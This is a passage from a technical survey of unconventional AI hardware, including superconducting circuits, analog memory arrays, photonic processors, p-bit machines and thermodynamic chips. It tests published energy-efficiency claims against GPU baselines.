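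Lower energy per switch is physically possible. Junctions with a tenth of the critical current would use 0.02 attojoules, still about 370 times the thermal energy *kT* at 4 kelvin. The gain with a large refrigerator would then rise to 80-fold. But a loop can hold a flux quantum only if its inductance is about Φ₀/*I*, so cutting the current tenfold requires ten times the inductance, which normally means a longer wire and a bigger loop.

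Size is the technology's main weakness. If each loop occupies a square 10 micrometres across, a square centimetre holds a million of them, whereas the same area of an H100 holds about 10 billion transistors. The problem is worst for memory, because each bit needs its own loop. A model with a billion 8-bit weights would need 8,000 square centimetres, or nearly 1,000 chips the size of an H100. The superconducting memory bit that Amir describes uses remarkably little energy, but it doesn't solve the size problem. A practical machine would probably keep most of its data in conventional memory at a higher temperature, and the connecting cables would carry heat into the cold part. IBM abandoned a Josephson computer in the 1980s, well before AI models had billions of weights to store.

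Some superconductors allow the loops to be smaller. In niobium titanium nitride, the inertia of the moving electrons adds a large inductance, so a short wire can provide as much inductance as a long one made of another material. Imec's superconducting programme uses this material in a process compatible with 300 mm silicon wafers. Michael Peeters of imec says the centre is working with foundries, large cloud companies and system makers to bring the technology towards practical computing.

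On 1 December 2026, imec and the American company Great Sky announced that they would develop superconducting AI chips together (Photonics Online, *Great Sky Partners With imec To Develop Next-Generation Superconducting AI Chips*). Great Sky's founders spent more than a decade on the underlying science at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and imec's venture arm has invested in the company. In Great Sky's design, superconducting circuits carry out a neural network's arithmetic in analog form rather than with pulse-based digital logic, and they communicate by single photons. Ordinary CMOS handles programming and control.

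An analog circuit might need far fewer switching events per MAC than the 1,000 assumed above, which would make the refrigeration calculation more favourable. Great Sky says that its architecture works near the physical limits of speed and efficiency, but neither partner published energy or speed figures with the announcement. The company has produced several test chips and has tried its technology on data from a fusion reactor. The partners next aim to make proof-of-concept chips that combine the superconducting circuits with commercial CMOS.

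## Prototypes of analog arithmetic in memory and light

A digital multiply-accumulate operation takes thousands of transistor switches. An analog circuit can do the same arithmetic by sending a current through one memory cell, or a beam of light through a partly transparent filter. Supporters of the two approaches have published gains of 100 to 100,000 times over GPUs, but the programmable chips they have built are only about half to three and a half times as energy-efficient as an Nvidia H100 GPU. Much of the gap comes from the converters between analog and digital signals, and much of the rest comes from comparisons on tasks that leave a GPU mostly idle.

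### Multiplying with resistors

In an analog memory array, each cell is an adjustable resistor where a row wire crosses a column wire. Each input is a voltage on one row, each weight is a cell's conductance (the current it passes per volt), and each column wire adds up the currents from its cells.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs,

*y*₁ = 3*x*₁ + 1*x*₂ and *y*₂ = 2*x*₁ + 4*x*₂,

and the inputs are *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 1. Let 10 microsiemens (10 microamperes per volt) stand for a weight of 1, and 0.1 volts for an input of 1. An output of 1 is then a current of 1 microampere.

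| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1, at 0.2 volts | 30 microsiemens: 6 microamperes | 20 microsiemens: 4 microamperes |
| Row 2, at 0.1 volts | 10 microsiemens: 1 microampere | 40 microsiemens: 4 microamperes |
| Current in the column wire | 7 microamperes | 8 microamperes |

The correct answers are 7 and 8. The array does all four MACs at once without moving the weights. A negative weight takes two cells, and the circuit subtracts one cell's current from the other's.

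A resistor turns *V*²*G* watts into heat, where *G* is its conductance. If the voltages stay on for 10 nanoseconds, the four cells together use 25 femtojoules, or about 6 per MAC. An H100 uses about 700 femtojoules for an 8-bit MAC, which is more than 100 times as much. It uses half that energy if half the weights are zero and it skips them. This comparison leaves out the energy used by everything around the grid and assumes that every cell has exactly the right conductance.

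### Errors in the cells

If the 30-microsiemens cell came out at 33, the first column would deliver 7.6 microamperes, which is closer to 8 than to 7. An analog sum keeps small errors like this, whereas a digital circuit removes them at each step by rounding every signal to 0 or 1.

Some errors arise during writing, because no two cells respond identically to the same write pulse. Engineers can read each cell back and correct it, which takes time and energy. Other errors change from one reading to the next, because the current through a cell fluctuates. Independent errors partly cancel, so the total error of 64 cells is only about 8 times that of one.

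Drift is harder to average away. In phase-change memory, the conductance falls roughly as *t*^−0.05, where *t* is the time since writing, so it drops by almost half between one minute and one year after writing. Multiplying all outputs by a common factor corrects most of the error, but not all of it, because cells drift at different rates.

The wires also add errors. Their resistance makes the voltage drop along each row, so distant cells receive less than they should. This limits how large an array can be.

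Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, explain that an analog machine that has to tolerate small disturbances can compute exactly what a digital computer can. Some people have credited analog machines with greater powers because an exact voltage could, in theory, hold an unlimited amount of information. Precision in an analog machine corresponds to memory in a digital one, and like memory it requires resources.

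### The price of conversion

The converters use most of that energy. An analog-to-digital converter finds which of 2ⁿ levels a signal is closest to, where *n* is the number of bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of levels and at least doubles the energy. At higher precision, thermal noise becomes the limit. Each extra bit then requires halving the noise voltage, which takes a capacitor four times as large and so four times the energy.

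Large arrays keep the conversion energy per MAC tolerable, because a column with 1,024 rows does 1,024 MACs for each conversion. The table assumes that an 8-bit conversion uses 2 picojoules and that each extra bit doubles the energy, which is optimistic at 12 bits.

| Converter precision | Energy per conversion | Per MAC with 64 rows | Per MAC with 1,024 rows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 bits | 0.125 picojoules | 2 femtojoules | 0.1 femtojoules |
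| 8 bits | 2 picojoules | 31 femtojoules | 2 femtojoules |
| 12 bits | 32 picojoules | 500 femtojoules | 31 femtojoules |

With 64 rows and 12 bits, the converter alone uses most of the energy that an H100 uses for an 8-bit MAC. Even 12 bits can't always hold the exact result, because the sum of 64 products of two 8-bit numbers can need 22 bits, all of which a digital chip keeps. Designers of analog arrays usually round the sum to about 8 bits or fewer and rely on the neural network to tolerate the lost precision.

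Researchers are also looking for smaller converters. *GEM3D-CIM* (Chakraborty, Singh and Jaiswal, 2026) simulated a 4-bit, 22 nm design with two stacked layers that uses its own memory cells as converters. This saves area around the array, but it is possible partly because the precision is low.

### Four kinds of memory cell

Several kinds of memory can act as the adjustable resistor. The table draws on *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), and on the capacitor-cell work described below.

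| Memory | How it holds a weight | Main weakness in an analog array |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phase-change | A material that is part crystal, part glass; heat pulses set the proportion | Conductance drifts, and writing takes a lot of heat |
| Resistive | A thin conducting filament that a voltage grows or breaks | Filaments differ from cell to cell |
| Flash | Charge on an electrically isolated gate | Slow, high-voltage writing that wears out the cell |
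| Capacitor | Charge that controls the current through a transistor | Charge leaks away within milliseconds or seconds |

The best type of memory cell depends on how often the weights change. A finished model can keep the same weights for months, which suits the first three types. They hold their contents without power, and one cell can store several bits. Training changes the weights at every step, so it would need cells that can be written quickly and many times. Flash typically survives 10,000 to 100,000 writes. At one write per second, even a cell that survives 100,000 would last little more than a day.

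IBM's HERMES, a complete research chip from 2023, uses phase-change cells. Its 64 arrays hold about 4 million weights in total, so a model with a billion weights would need about 240 such chips. Katti and colleagues list its power as 6.49 watts. It completes 63.1 trillion operations per second (9.7 trillion per joule) in a fast mode and 16.1 trillion per second (2.5 trillion per joule) in a more precise one.

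Katti and colleagues compare HERMES with an H100, which they put at 5.65 trillion operations per joule. That figure includes operations on zeros that the chip skips. Without them, the H100 performs 2.8 trillion operations per joule, so HERMES is about 3.4 times as efficient in its fast mode and slightly less efficient in its precise mode. HERMES is made on a 14 nm process, at least two generations behind the H100's, so a newer version could be more efficient. Still, even the fast mode's gain is far from 100-fold.

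### Attention in capacitors

The largest published claim for in-memory computing concerns the attention step of a language model. For every token (fragment of text), the model stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. To produce the next token, it multiplies a new list, the query, by all the stored keys to get a score for each earlier token, then adds up the values, weighted by those scores. A GPU has to fetch all of each user's stored keys and values again for every new token.

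*Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2024) describes circuits, designed at the Jülich research centre in Germany, that keep the record in capacitors and do both multiplications there. The query arrives as voltage pulses of up to 15 nanoseconds. A longer pulse lets more charge through each cell, so the charge on the column wire is the sum of the products. A small circuit turns this charge directly into a new pulse, dropping negative results, and sends it to a second array that holds the values. This avoids a conventional converter between the two steps. The signal becomes a digital number only at the end, when a counter measures the pulse.

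The precision is low, with 4 bits for the query, 3 for the stored numbers and 5 for the output. Wire losses limit each array to 64 × 64 cells, so one attention unit that covers the last 1,024 tokens needs 16 pairs of arrays.

An ordinary model doesn't run well on such circuits without changes. When Leroux and colleagues moved an adapted version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, onto a simulation of the real cells, its perplexity was 1,757. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, and lower is better. Rescaling the signals in each layer reduced it to 21, and further training reduced it again. They report text performance comparable to the original GPT-2.

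They estimate that the circuits cut the latency of attention by up to 100 times and its energy use by up to 100,000 times compared with GPUs. Ulmann and colleagues, who include Manea, estimate an energy reduction of up to 10,000 times. Both figures are based on circuit simulations.

The 100,000-fold saving depends heavily on the choice of baseline. At 5 picojoules per bit, fetching a 16-bit number from external memory takes 80 picojoules. Dividing that by 100,000 would leave less than 1 femtojoule per MAC, below the range of 1 to 100 femtojoules that Mamaluy and colleagues give for analog schemes. The GPU in the comparison must therefore have used much more than 80 picojoules per MAC, probably because a model as small as GPT-2 leaves most of the chip powered but idle. A digital chip that kept the record in its own SRAM as 8-bit numbers could do the read and the MAC for roughly 1 picojoule,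 an 80-fold saving over the external fetch without any analog arithmetic.

Another difficulty is that charge leaks from the silicon version of the cell, with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. If a model produces 1,000 tokens per second, the circuit has to hold each token for about a second, 200 times as long. It would need constant refreshing, or transistors made of materials such as indium gallium zinc oxide, which can hold a charge for seconds. The circuit would also need many arrays. The record of one user of Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, takes 8 gigabits, or 500 million 16-bit values, enough to fill about 120,000 arrays.

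The idea is still good, because attention reads a lot of data that users can't share. But if attention took 30 per cent of a model's energy, eliminating that energy use would make the whole model only 1.4 times as efficient.

### Multiplying with light

An optical filter that passes a fraction *w* of a beam with power *x* transmits power *wx*, so it multiplies the two numbers. A photodetector that collects several filtered beams adds these products, because its current is proportional to the beams' total power.

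A common adjustable filter is the Mach–Zehnder interferometer. It splits a beam between two paths and joins them again. If the two waves arrive in step they add up, and if they arrive half a wavelength apart they cancel. A heater or a voltage on one path delays its wave by an angle φ, and the fraction of the power that emerges is

*w* = cos²(φ/2).

A delay of 120 degrees gives a weight of 0.25, so an input of 0.8 comes out as 0.2. Two fast modulators in a row can do the same multiplication, with the first setting the input *x* and the second setting the weight *w*.

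Interferometers can also compute with the amplitude and phase of light waves instead of their power. Any matrix can be factored into two matrices that mix the waves without loss and one that scales them. A mesh of interferometers can do the mixing, and attenuators do the scaling. *Silicon Photonic Phase Shifters and Their Applications* describes an early neural network of this kind that used 56 interferometers. It recognised spoken vowels in 2017. A 64 × 64 matrix would need about 4,000 interferometers.

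A ring resonator, a tiny loop of waveguide next to a straight one, takes less space. It captures light whose wavelength fits a whole number of times around the loop, and tuning the loop sets how much of that colour it removes. If each input has its own colour, a row of rings can weight them all in a single waveguide. However, the rings are sensitive to temperature, according to Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026) in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*.

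Speed is the main attraction of computing with light. Silicon accelerators pass numbers through a grid of small processors one step at a time, whereas light crosses a chip in a fraction of a nanosecond. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* explains that the whole matrix product is ready before the input changes to its next value.

Precision is the main weakness of arithmetic with light. Light arrives as photons, and a beam that delivers *n* of them on average fluctuates by √*n*. Limiting the error to one part in 256 therefore takes at least 256², or about 65,000, photons, and each extra bit of precision takes four times as many. At the infrared wavelengths in common use, 65,000 photons carry about 8 femtojoules. That is very little energy, but on the chips that Morison and colleagues model (below), only 1 or 2 per cent of the light gets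 through, even before the chip splits it among many paths. The laser has to emit more light to make up for these losses, and the detectors add noise.

Light also can't stay in one place, so photonic machines keep their data in electronic memory. They need electronics for the nonlinear step between layers as well.

### Lightelligence, Lightmatter and Microsoft

In April 2025 *Nature* published processors from two companies, Lightelligence and Lightmatter. In September it published a third from Microsoft.

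Lightelligence's PACE multiplies a 64 × 64 matrix by a list of 64 numbers. One chip holds more than 16,000 photonic components and is bonded to a 28 nm CMOS chip that controls them. Liu and colleagues, who work for the company, report an average accuracy of 7.61 bits and a latency of 3 nanoseconds. Lightelligence's *Nature Publishes Xizhi Technology's Optoelectronic Hybrid Computing Achievement* (2026) dates PACE to 2021, and the company launched a successor with a 128 × 128 matrix in March 2025.

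PACE's main test was the Ising problem, in which a machine looks for the best combination of many linked yes-or-no choices by repeatedly multiplying by the same matrix. PACE found solutions about 100 times faster than GPUs, but this is an advantage in latency. Each step is just 8,192 operations and has to wait for the one before it, so a GPU can use only a small fraction of its hardware. When fully used, an H100 completes more than 100 times as many operations per second as PACE.

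*Metadevices that compute* (Hadia, Tsilipakos and colleagues, 2026) lists PACE at 8.19 trillion operations per second and 2.38 trillion operations per joule with its lasers included, or 4.21 trillion per joule without them. The chip therefore draws about 3.4 watts, of which the lasers use over 40 per cent. PACE is slightly less efficient than an H100, but would appear 50 per cent more efficient if the lasers were left out.

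Lightmatter's Envise is closer to a general AI accelerator. It combines four 128 × 128 photonic cores with 12 nm control chips in one package. It has run the image classifier ResNet, the 2018 language model BERT, and a program that plays Atari games. On a standard set of small images, it kept 97.8 per cent of the accuracy of 32-bit arithmetic without retraining. It does this by storing numbers in blocks that share a scale, so that each block uses all of the converters' limited range.

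Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) reports a processor that multiplies with light and performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, using 78 watts of electrical and 1.6 watts of optical power. At 16 bits, it has a fifteenth of an H100's throughput and performs 0.8 trillion operations per joule, compared with the H100's 1.4 trillion. The package contains about a million photonic components and 50 billion transistors, more than half as many transistors as an H100.

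Microsoft used three-dimensional optics instead of a flat chip. Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (2025) describe its machine in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*. Sixteen tiny lamps shine through a liquid-crystal screen onto 16 light detectors. The lamps' brightness represents the inputs, and the screen's pixels represent the weights. Analog electronics then apply the nonlinear step and drive the lamps again. Each loop takes about 20 nanoseconds. The machine repeats the loop until the signals settle, and only then converts them into digital numbers.

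The optical prototype holds 256 weights at 9-bit precision, and can process 4,096 by handling them in 16 batches. It classified images of handwritten digits and clothing, and its answers matched those of a digital simulation 99.8 per cent of the time. Most of the network was still digital. A conventional computer first reduced each image to 16 numbers using 12,544 weights, about 50 times as many as the optics held.

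Kalinin and colleagues project an efficiency of 500 trillion operations per joule for a machine with 100 million weights, over 100 times that of leading GPUs. The prototype does about 0.026 trillion operations per second, and the projected machine would do 400,000 trillion, roughly 16 million times as many. It would need 390,000 times as many weights and a loop running 40 times faster. It would also have to fit each weight on one pixel of the screen, where the prototype uses 120. None of these steps is physically impossible, but the 100-fold figure remains a design goal until they are achieved.

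Microsoft's machine also suits one type of network, which applies the same layer repeatedly. In simulation, this repetition took nine times as long as a single pass through an equivalent ordinary network. If the ordinary network works equally well, the machine's advantage over a GPU shrinks to about 12-fold.

### Operations per joule

The table sets these machines beside two Nvidia accelerators. A trillion operations per joule is the same as one picojoule per operation.

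| Machine | Precision | Trillion operations per second | Watts | Trillion operations per joule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 16-bit | 989 | 700 | 1.4 |
| H100 | 8-bit | 1,979 | 700 | 2.8 |
| B200 | 8-bit | 4,500 | 1,000 | 4.5 |
| HERMES, precise mode | analog | 16.1 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| HERMES, fast mode | analog | 63.1 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| PACE, with lasers | about 7.6 bits | 8.19 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
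| Envise | 16-bit, shared scale | 65.5 | 79.6 | 0.8 |
| Microsoft, projected | 8-bit | 400,000 | 800 | 500 |

The comparison isn't exact. Hadia and colleagues decline to calculate any ratios, warning that researchers count optical operations differently and include different parts of the system. Nvidia's figures are peak throughput divided by rated power, and real workloads often fall short of the peak. Even so, judging by the table, the photonic processors built so far almost certainly offer no large energy saving.

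A detailed model suggests that better engineering alone won't quickly change this. In *On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores*, Morison, Al-Kayed and colleagues (2026) studied designs that send many colours of light through the same modulators. Others had projected hundreds of trillions of operations per second for such designs, including a projection of 262 trillion from an experiment that drove a single pair of modulators. Morison and colleagues added up the noise and power of every component and searched for the most efficient design at each precision.

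| Precision | Best photonic design (trillion operations per joule) | Digital chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 bits | 3.9 | about 12 (NorthPole) |
| 4 bits | 1.4 | about 6 (NorthPole), 12.3 (Nvidia B300) |
| 8 bits | 0.025 | 2.8 (H100), 4.5 (B200) |

The photonic design becomes about 150 times less efficient as precision rises from 2 to 8 bits. Receivers and converters use the most power at low precision, and optical amplifiers use the most from 5 bits upwards. The model leaves out memory and cooling, which makes the photonic design look more efficient than it would be. The bit counts also aren't quite comparable, because in the photonic design they describe the accuracy of the final sum. The result applies only to this family of designs. Morison and colleagues say the best remedies are more efficient amplifiers and lower losses where light enters the chip. But halving the amplifiers' power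 would raise efficiency only 1.1-fold at 2 bits and 1.5-fold at 6 bits.

Some papers report much larger gains. ACCEL, an optical chip for recognising images, reached 74,800 trillion operations per joule, about 26,000 times the H100's 8-bit figure. More than 99 per cent of those operations happen as light passes through a fixed mask, and the designers count them as the number of digital steps needed to imitate the mask's effect. Energy per answer is a better measure. Based on figures listed by Hadia and colleagues, ACCEL uses about 4 nanojoules to sort an image into one of three classes. An H100 could do about 12,500 operations with that energy, probably too few for the same task, so ACCEL may well have an advantage there, although it can't be programmed to run a language model.

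Design studies need the same care. *Light-Bound Transformers* (2026) reports that optical accelerators beat an A100, Nvidia's AI chip from 2020, by 100 to 1000 times on a small vision model, even though converters use most of their energy. A hundred times the A100's peak 16-bit efficiency would be 78 trillion operations per joule, over 30 times what PACE achieved in hardware, so the A100 was probably running far below its peak. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026) attributes the wide variation in such claims to differences in workload and precision, and to whether researchers count the lasers, the converters and the circuits that keep the optics calibrated.

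### How proponents answer the precision problem

Supporters of analog hardware reply that neural networks don't need much precision. Lightmatter points out that AI has moved from 32-bit numbers to formats as small as 4 bits, and that photonic computing gains exponentially from each reduction. In the model by Morison and colleagues, going from 8 bits to 4 makes the photonic design 56 times more efficient. Digital chips gain much less, with the B300 at 4 bits being 2.7 times as efficient as the B200 at 8. The trend therefore favours analog hardware, but digital chips are so far ahead that they still lead at 2 bits.

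Training can also prepare a network for the hardware's errors, usually by adding similar errors during training so that the network learns weights that tolerate them. Kalinin and colleagues trained their networks on a digital copy of the optical machine, then transferred the weights to the machine without further adjustment. Others use the hardware itself during training. The chip processes an example, a computer measures the error in the output, and the weights change to reduce it. This corrects even for faults that nobody has modelled. It works less well for a company that wants to run one model on 10,000 chips, because each chip has different faults and may need its own round of training.

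Microsoft's repeated loop also offers some protection against noise. The signals move towards a stable pattern, and if noise pushes them away, the next pass pulls them back. In an ordinary deep network, errors can build up from layer to layer.

The most ambitious way to overcome analog imprecision is to correct the result over several passes. Suppose a machine has to solve 4*x* = 10 but can only divide inaccurately, multiplying by 0.2 instead of 0.25. Its first answer is 2. An accurate multiplication shows that 4 × 2 falls short of 10 by 2, so the machine multiplies this shortfall by 0.2 and adds the result, 0.4, to its first answer, giving 2.4. Repeating the correction gives 2.48 and then 2.496, and the error shrinks fivefold each time.

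Zhong Sun's group at Peking University used this method in an equation solver made of resistive memory, described in *Nature Electronics* in October 2025. One array gives a rough solution to a system of equations in a single step. Other arrays multiply accurately by splitting each number into slices of a few bits, multiplying the slices separately, and shifting the results into place before adding them. With cells that store only 3 bits, the group solved systems with 16 unknowns to 24-bit precision. It estimated that the approach could deliver 1,000 times the throughput and 100 times the energy efficiency of leading digital processors at the same precision.

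The impressive precision removes an old objection to analog computing. But the two large gains are estimates, and they apply to solving systems of equations, which is hard for a GPU when the systems are small. Neural networks mostly do multiplication, at 4 to 8 bits. Digital chips need about a sixteenth as much energy for 8-bit multiplication as for 32-bit, so the comparison at high precision has little bearing on AI.

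Extra passes also use more energy. *LightMat-HP* (2026) describes a photonic system with adjustable precision that reaches 0.039 trillion floating-point operations per joule on large matrices, far less than an H100 achieves. The laser uses about 12 per cent of the power, and most of the rest goes to the interface between optics and electronics.

### Light between chips

Data centres are adopting light for links between chips well before they adopt it for arithmetic. Lightmatter has also moved towards links, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that its recent products are overwhelmingly for this purpose. One of them, the Passage M1000, carries 114 trillion bits per second. When Lightmatter presented its photonic processor, it called the work a look ahead and said that today's problem is connecting millions of chips. By late 2025 it was showing four racks of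 production hardware for links, according to the company's *Building What Comes Next*.

Using light to carry digital data is much easier than using it for analog arithmetic, because the receiver only has to distinguish a 1 from a 0. Sending 8 bits as separate pulses of 100 photons each would take at most 800 photons, compared with about 65,000 to send them as one of 256 brightness levels. A digital link also needs no high-precision converter, and software can detect and repair the occasional wrong bit.

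Light also has an advantage over long distances. An electrical signal has to charge the whole wire, so its energy grows with the wire's length, while light loses very little in a fibre. Nearly all the energy of an optical link goes into the lasers and electronics at its two ends. That fixed amount of energy is far too high for a link of a few micrometres inside a chip, but well justified for one of several metres. In a photonic processor, by contrast, the signals start and finish in electronic memory on the same package, so converting them to light uses extra energy that only savings in the arithmetic can offset.

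Telecommunications companies have spent decades improving lasers, fibres and detectors to carry data. Data centres can therefore adopt optical links without changing the chips' arithmetic, number formats or the models they run. The links reduce only the energy and time spent on communication, and CMOS circuits still perform the multiply-accumulate operations (MACs).

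## Machines that compute with noise, oscillations or quantum states

Analog arrays and photonic chips perform the same multiplications as a digital chip, and noise limits their precision. Other machines run models whose steps are random draws or physical movements, so the circuit's own noise or natural motion carries out part of the calculation. Their developers project that they will use 1,000 to 10,000 times less energy than GPUs. The savings measured so far range from about 4-fold to 50-fold, on optimisation problems run on ordinary programmable CMOS chips.

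### Random bits that influence one another

A p-bit (probabilistic bit) is a circuit whose output flips at random between two values, written +1 and −1. An input voltage sets how much time it spends at each. For an input of strength *I*,

probability of +1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*I*)).

With no input, the p-bit behaves like a fair coin. When the input *I* is 1, it is in the +1 state 88 per cent of the time.

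P-bits become useful when they influence each other. The input to p-bit *i* is then

*I*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ + Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ,

where *x*ⱼ is the present value of a neighbour, *J*ᵢⱼ the weight of the connection and *h*ᵢ a fixed bias. Take two p-bits with no bias and a weight of 1. Each update makes one of them copy the other with 88 per cent probability. Whatever the starting point, the pair soon spends 44 per cent of its time with both at +1, 44 per cent with both at −1, and 6 per cent in each of the two mixed states. This is a Boltzmann distribution, in which a state with energy *E* occurs with probability proportional to e^(−*E*). Here the energy is −*J**x*₁*x*₂, so agreement has the lower energy.

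Updating p-bits in this way is called Gibbs sampling. P-bits without a direct connection can update at the same time, so designers can lay them out like a chessboard and have the chip update all the white squares, then all the black ones. Training adjusts the weights and biases until states that resemble the training data have low energy. To generate an image, the machine runs the network until it settles, then reads the p-bits that represent pixels.

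A network can take extremely long to settle. Suppose it has learned to produce shoes and shirts, and every route between them passes through states with energy higher by 20. The chance of reaching such a state is around e^(−20), or one in 500 million, so a network that starts with shoes keeps producing shoes. The better a single network fits varied data, the higher these energy barriers tend to be.

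### Extropic's denoising machine

Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025) propose a way round this problem in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*. All except Isaac Chuang of MIT work at the start-up Extropic. They borrow the method of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. For training, a computer flips random pixels in a real image until only noise is left, and the model learns to undo one stage at a time. Extra connections hold each new image close to the previous, noisier one, so a network never has to cross from one distant valley to another. The model chains two to eight networks, each a grid of 70 × 70 p-bits. In each network, 834 of the 4,900 p-bits hold the data and the others help capture patterns in it.

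The team built and measured only the circuit that makes random bits. It has about ten transistors and produces 10 million bits per second, using about 350 attojoules per bit, roughly ten times the energy needed to switch one transistor. The team simulated the networks on a GPU and used physical models to estimate the energy used by the wires, the clock and the small resistor networks that add up each p-bit's inputs.

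The main test used images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, converted to pure black and white. Jelinčič and colleagues scored the generated images by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares their statistics with those of real images; a lower score means a closer match.

One complete p-bit update would use an estimated 2 femtojoules, so 250 rounds of updates on 4,900 p-bits would use about 2.5 nanojoules. The paper's more detailed estimate is 1.6 nanojoules per denoising step, or 13 nanojoules for eight steps. The conventional models, which ran on an A100 GPU, included small variational autoencoders (VAEs), neural networks that turn random numbers into an image in a single pass. A VAE with an FID of 27.4 used 150 microjoules per image, about 12,000 times the estimate for eight denoising steps. This is close to the paper's headline estimate of a 10,000-fold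 energy saving at equal quality.

Simulating the same p-bit networks on a GPU would take about 100 microjoules per image, according to the paper. On a GPU, the algorithm would therefore use no less energy than a VAE, so the projected saving comes from the circuit.

The baseline favours the new machine, though, because the theoretical GPU figures assume 32-bit arithmetic at 19.5 trillion operations per second and 400 watts, or 0.05 trillion operations per joule. An H100 performs 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. If a VAE worked equally well with 8 bits and kept an H100 fully busy, a 10,000-fold advantage would shrink to about 170-fold. Jelinčič and colleagues also write that their model "almost certainly underestimates" the energy of a complete device, and that such models usually agree with detailed designs to within a factor of ten. If the device used ten times as much energy as estimated,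 the advantage would fall to 17-fold. The p-bits' advantage would probably be larger in practice, because small networks rarely keep a GPU busy.

The projected energy saving was much smaller on harder images. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the team added a neural network that translates between pictures and the p-bits' binary codes. The combination matched a conventional generator whose network had about ten times as many parameters. The projected saving was only about tenfold, because the added neural network still runs on ordinary hardware.

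### From one circuit to whole machines

Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) announced that the company had completed the design of Z1, a chip with 269,568 p-bits, each connected to 16 neighbours, and planned to offer early access in 2027. Extropic gives a sampling rate above 50 million per second and a power below 1 watt. If every p-bit updates 50 million times a second and the chip draws the full watt, one update takes 74 femtojoules, 37 times the 2025 estimate. Each clothing image would then take 0.7 microjoules, about 1/200 of the VAE's 150 microjoules. The chip may use less energy than this, since 1 watt is an upper limit.

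Z1's results on generative-AI benchmarks are still to come. In a July announcement of planned US government funding, Extropic (2026) lists producing them among the work the money would support. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026), which describes Extropic's method for translating programs into networks of p-bits, states that its results should not be taken as an end-to-end demonstration of energy efficiency.

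*Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) reports measurements of p-bits imitated in digital logic, using a machine made of FPGAs, chips whose logic users can rewire. The machine performed annealing, in which the p-bits start out very random and gradually become less so, until the network settles into a state of low energy. With a million p-bits, it reached the target quality 17 to 25 times faster than a GPU and used 3.6 to 5.1 times less energy. A smaller machine, on a problem a twentieth the size, used under 2 per cent of the GPU's energy. The speed comparison leaves out the fixed time needed to start each run.

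FPGAs are CMOS chips, so these gains come from a new architecture on the existing hardware base. A custom digital chip would probably use even less energy, because the switches that make an FPGA rewirable use extra energy. Such a chip would be the right baseline for judging p-bits that draw on physical noise.

### Voltages that fluctuate around an answer

Other machines use continuous voltages instead of bits. Heat makes any voltage in a circuit fluctuate slightly. If the energy stored at a voltage *x* is ½*ax*², the average of *x*² is *kT*/*a*, so measuring the fluctuations gives 1/*a*. With several coupled voltages and an energy of ½Σ*A*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, the average of each product *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ is *kT* times an entry in the inverse of the matrix *A*. The circuit thus inverts the matrix while other electronics record the averages. Measuring an average with an error of 1 per cent takes about 20,000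 independent readings, and halving the error takes four times as many.

The start-up Normal Computing has built machines of this kind. *Physics as Computation*, a survey from April 2026, reports that a prototype with eight coupled circuits on a printed board drew samples from bell-curve distributions and inverted matrices. The company then designed a chip, CN101, which according to TechRadar is meant for large-scale linear algebra and random sampling.

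ARIA's *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) reports that CN101 produced data in its first test, in August 2025. ARIA, a British government research agency funding the project, calls the test a success but gives no figures for energy, speed or accuracy. It adds that nobody yet knows how far the approach can scale. Normal Computing advertises up to 1,000 times better energy efficiency on selected workloads, which ARIA presents as the target of a roadmap that begins with CN101.

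A circuit takes time to settle, and programming one to do something useful is hard. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory work on both problems. *Physics as Computation* describes a framework they published in early 2026 for training these machines. Physical hardware could then run the trained network with far less energy, but training has so far required expensive digital simulation.

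An earlier simulation study, *Nonlinear thermodynamic computing out of equilibrium* (2024), trained model circuits to compute a cosine and recognise handwritten digits. The circuits worked at energies of about 10 *kT*, roughly a thousandth of what a transistor switch uses. Some networks trained without noise still worked when the noise was comparable to their own energies, but this depended on how their units were connected.

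Whitelam (2025), in *Generative thermodynamic computing*, extended the idea to generating images. Noise degrades training images step by step, and training sets the couplings so that the circuit's thermal motion tends to reverse the process. Generation uses no neural network. The demonstration was again a digital simulation. A physical version would need amplifiers and converters to read the fluctuating voltages. Because these use ordinary circuit energies, the whole machine would use far more than 10 *kT* per step.

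### Coupled oscillators

An oscillator repeats a cycle, and its phase θ is its position in that cycle. When oscillators are connected, each changes the pace of the others. The Kuramoto model describes this as

dθᵢ/d*t* = ωᵢ + Σ *K*ᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ),

where ωᵢ is the oscillator's own speed and *K*ᵢⱼ the strength of a connection. If *K* is positive and oscillator *j* is slightly ahead, the sine is positive and oscillator *i* speeds up to join it. A negative *K* drives the two half a cycle apart. *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026) notes that researchers use the same kind of model for fireflies that flash together and for power grids.

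When all oscillators have the same natural speed and each connection acts equally in both directions, the network always moves towards a lower value of

*E* = −½ Σ *K*ᵢⱼ cos(θⱼ − θᵢ).

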